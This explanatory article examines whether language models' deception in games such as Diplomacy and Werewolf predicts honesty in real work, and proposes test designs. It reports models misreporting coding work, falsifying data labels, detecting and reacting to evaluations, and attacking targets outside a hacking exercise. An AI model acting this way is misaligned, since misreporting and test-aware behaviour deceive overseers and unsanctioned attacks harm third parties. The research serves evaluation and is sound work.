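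GPT-6 Astra is a good reason not to judge a model's honesty by its skill at games. It came first in Patel's Blood on the Clocktower ranking, where the evil team has to lie, yet it reported its work more honestly than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks that OpenAI selected because they tempt models to misreport their work, Sol made misleading claims about four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often.

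The best evidence of a connection between the two settings comes from another experiment in *Four Bridges*, which applied two methods for making models more honest, both developed outside this game, to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. One method, steering, adjusts the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty while it runs. The other trains the model to prefer honest answers even when small changes to its input push it towards dishonest ones. The unmodified model behaved deceptively in 86% of games, compared with none under the strongest steering and 6% after the honesty training.

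This time, honesty hurt the model's results. The unmodified model had a food room to itself in 80% of games, but this fell to 27% under the strongest steering and 37% after the training. The other agents, all copies of Gemma 4 31B, tended to believe Qwen's warnings and could reach a safe room before Qwen did. The researchers can't rule out that the methods also made Qwen a weaker player, and they tested only one model. Still, methods developed outside the game also worked in it, which suggests that deception in the two settings has some causes in common.

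### What a model knows about the test

A model can usually detect that it is playing a game, and a model in a safety test may detect signs that it is being tested. Good results are therefore less reassuring, because the test itself may have prompted the good behavior. Bad results are also less alarming, since the model may be treating its actions as having no real consequences.

OpenAI's report includes an example of each problem. In tests by Apollo, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be under evaluation in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

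The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite problem when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be simulated, these results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

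The drop from 60 runs to two also shows how much a clear instruction can matter. Diplomacy experiments that never tell a model to be honest with other players can't show whether it would follow such an instruction.

*Four Bridges* argues that models should behave better when they suspect they are being tested, so its figures probably understate how often they would deceive in real use. But if models take deception less seriously in a game, that would make the figures too high, and the data don't show which effect is stronger.

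Tests outside games have the same weakness. Smith and colleagues asked models how plausible the prompts in MASK were. Larger and newer models found most of them unconvincing, and models often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Models may therefore have been playing a role in MASK as well as in Among Us, so comparing the two may not show how behaviour in a game relates to ordinary behaviour.

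More realistic tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each redo the final step with simulated tools. An automated monitor found serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. Astra mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases. This is fairly good evidence that Astra didn't behave better only because it suspected a test, although a model can suspect one without writing it down.

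### A stronger test

Diplomacy would be a much better test of honesty if the developer gave the model an explicit rule before the game. The model could keep secrets and surprise its opponents, but it could not say anything it believed to be false. If it dropped a promised move, it would have to tell the other player before orders were due. Requiring this warning would close the gap in Cicero's design that left England waiting for support. The model would have to follow the rule even if doing so lost it the game.

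The test needs situations in which following the rule lowers the model's expected score, or it will have the same flaw as Go. Researchers could use a program that evaluates Diplomacy positions to find situations in which breaking the rule would raise that score by 0, 5, 10 or 20 percentage points, then count violations at each level. Shi and colleagues list this kind of comparison among the main ways to detect strategic deception. A model that breaks the rule 4% of the time at every level is probably making mistakes. If the rate instead rises from 0% to 2%, 9% and 30% as the gain increases, mistakes are a much less likely explanation.

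A clean record is also weak evidence unless it covers many trials. If a model never breaks the rule in *n* independent situations, its true rate of breaking it could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). That upper limit is about 10% after 30 clean decisions and 1% after 300.

The test also needs an overseer whom the model can mislead. After each game, an operator who has not seen the model's messages could ask it whether it broke the rule. If the operator will remove it from the next game for a violation, the model is worse off for admitting one. The researchers then compare its answer with the full log, which includes the plan the model wrote before each message.

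| | Truthful report to the operator | False report to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept the rule** | Honest with both opponents and overseer | Probably confused about what it did |
| **Broke the rule** | Deceives opponents, but the overseer can correct it | May be deceiving both |

Existing Diplomacy experiments can't show whether a model that breaks the rule admits it or hides it. Some false reports will be honest mistakes, so the operator should show the model the relevant messages and ask again. In half the games, the operator could tell the model in advance that someone will check the log. If the model reports truthfully only in those games, its honesty depends on the threat of being caught.

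Finally, each situation in the game needs a matching task outside it. Suppose a model playing France has promised to support England into Belgium and then gets a better offer from Germany. In the matching task, an agent that buys parts for a company has promised an order to one supplier and then gets a better offer from another. It can tell the first supplier about the change, say nothing, or falsely confirm the order, and then it reports to its manager. Both tasks should use the same model version and reasoning setting, and offer the same gain from breaking the promise. Building the matching tasks from records of real work, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks, would make them more believable.

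*Lies We Can See* included 12 models, too few to determine whether a model's behavior in the game predicts its behavior at work. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Researchers could test the effect of training with copies of a single model. They would train some copies to win Werewolf by any means, and others to win a game that involves just as much talking but no lying. A third set would play Werewolf with a reminder in every prompt that lying is acceptable only in this game. All the copies would then do the same office tasks. If the copies that played Werewolf without a reminder misled their managers more often than those that played the honest game, training on Werewolf would have made them more deceptive outside it. If the copies with the reminder did not, developers would have an easy way to prevent this effect.
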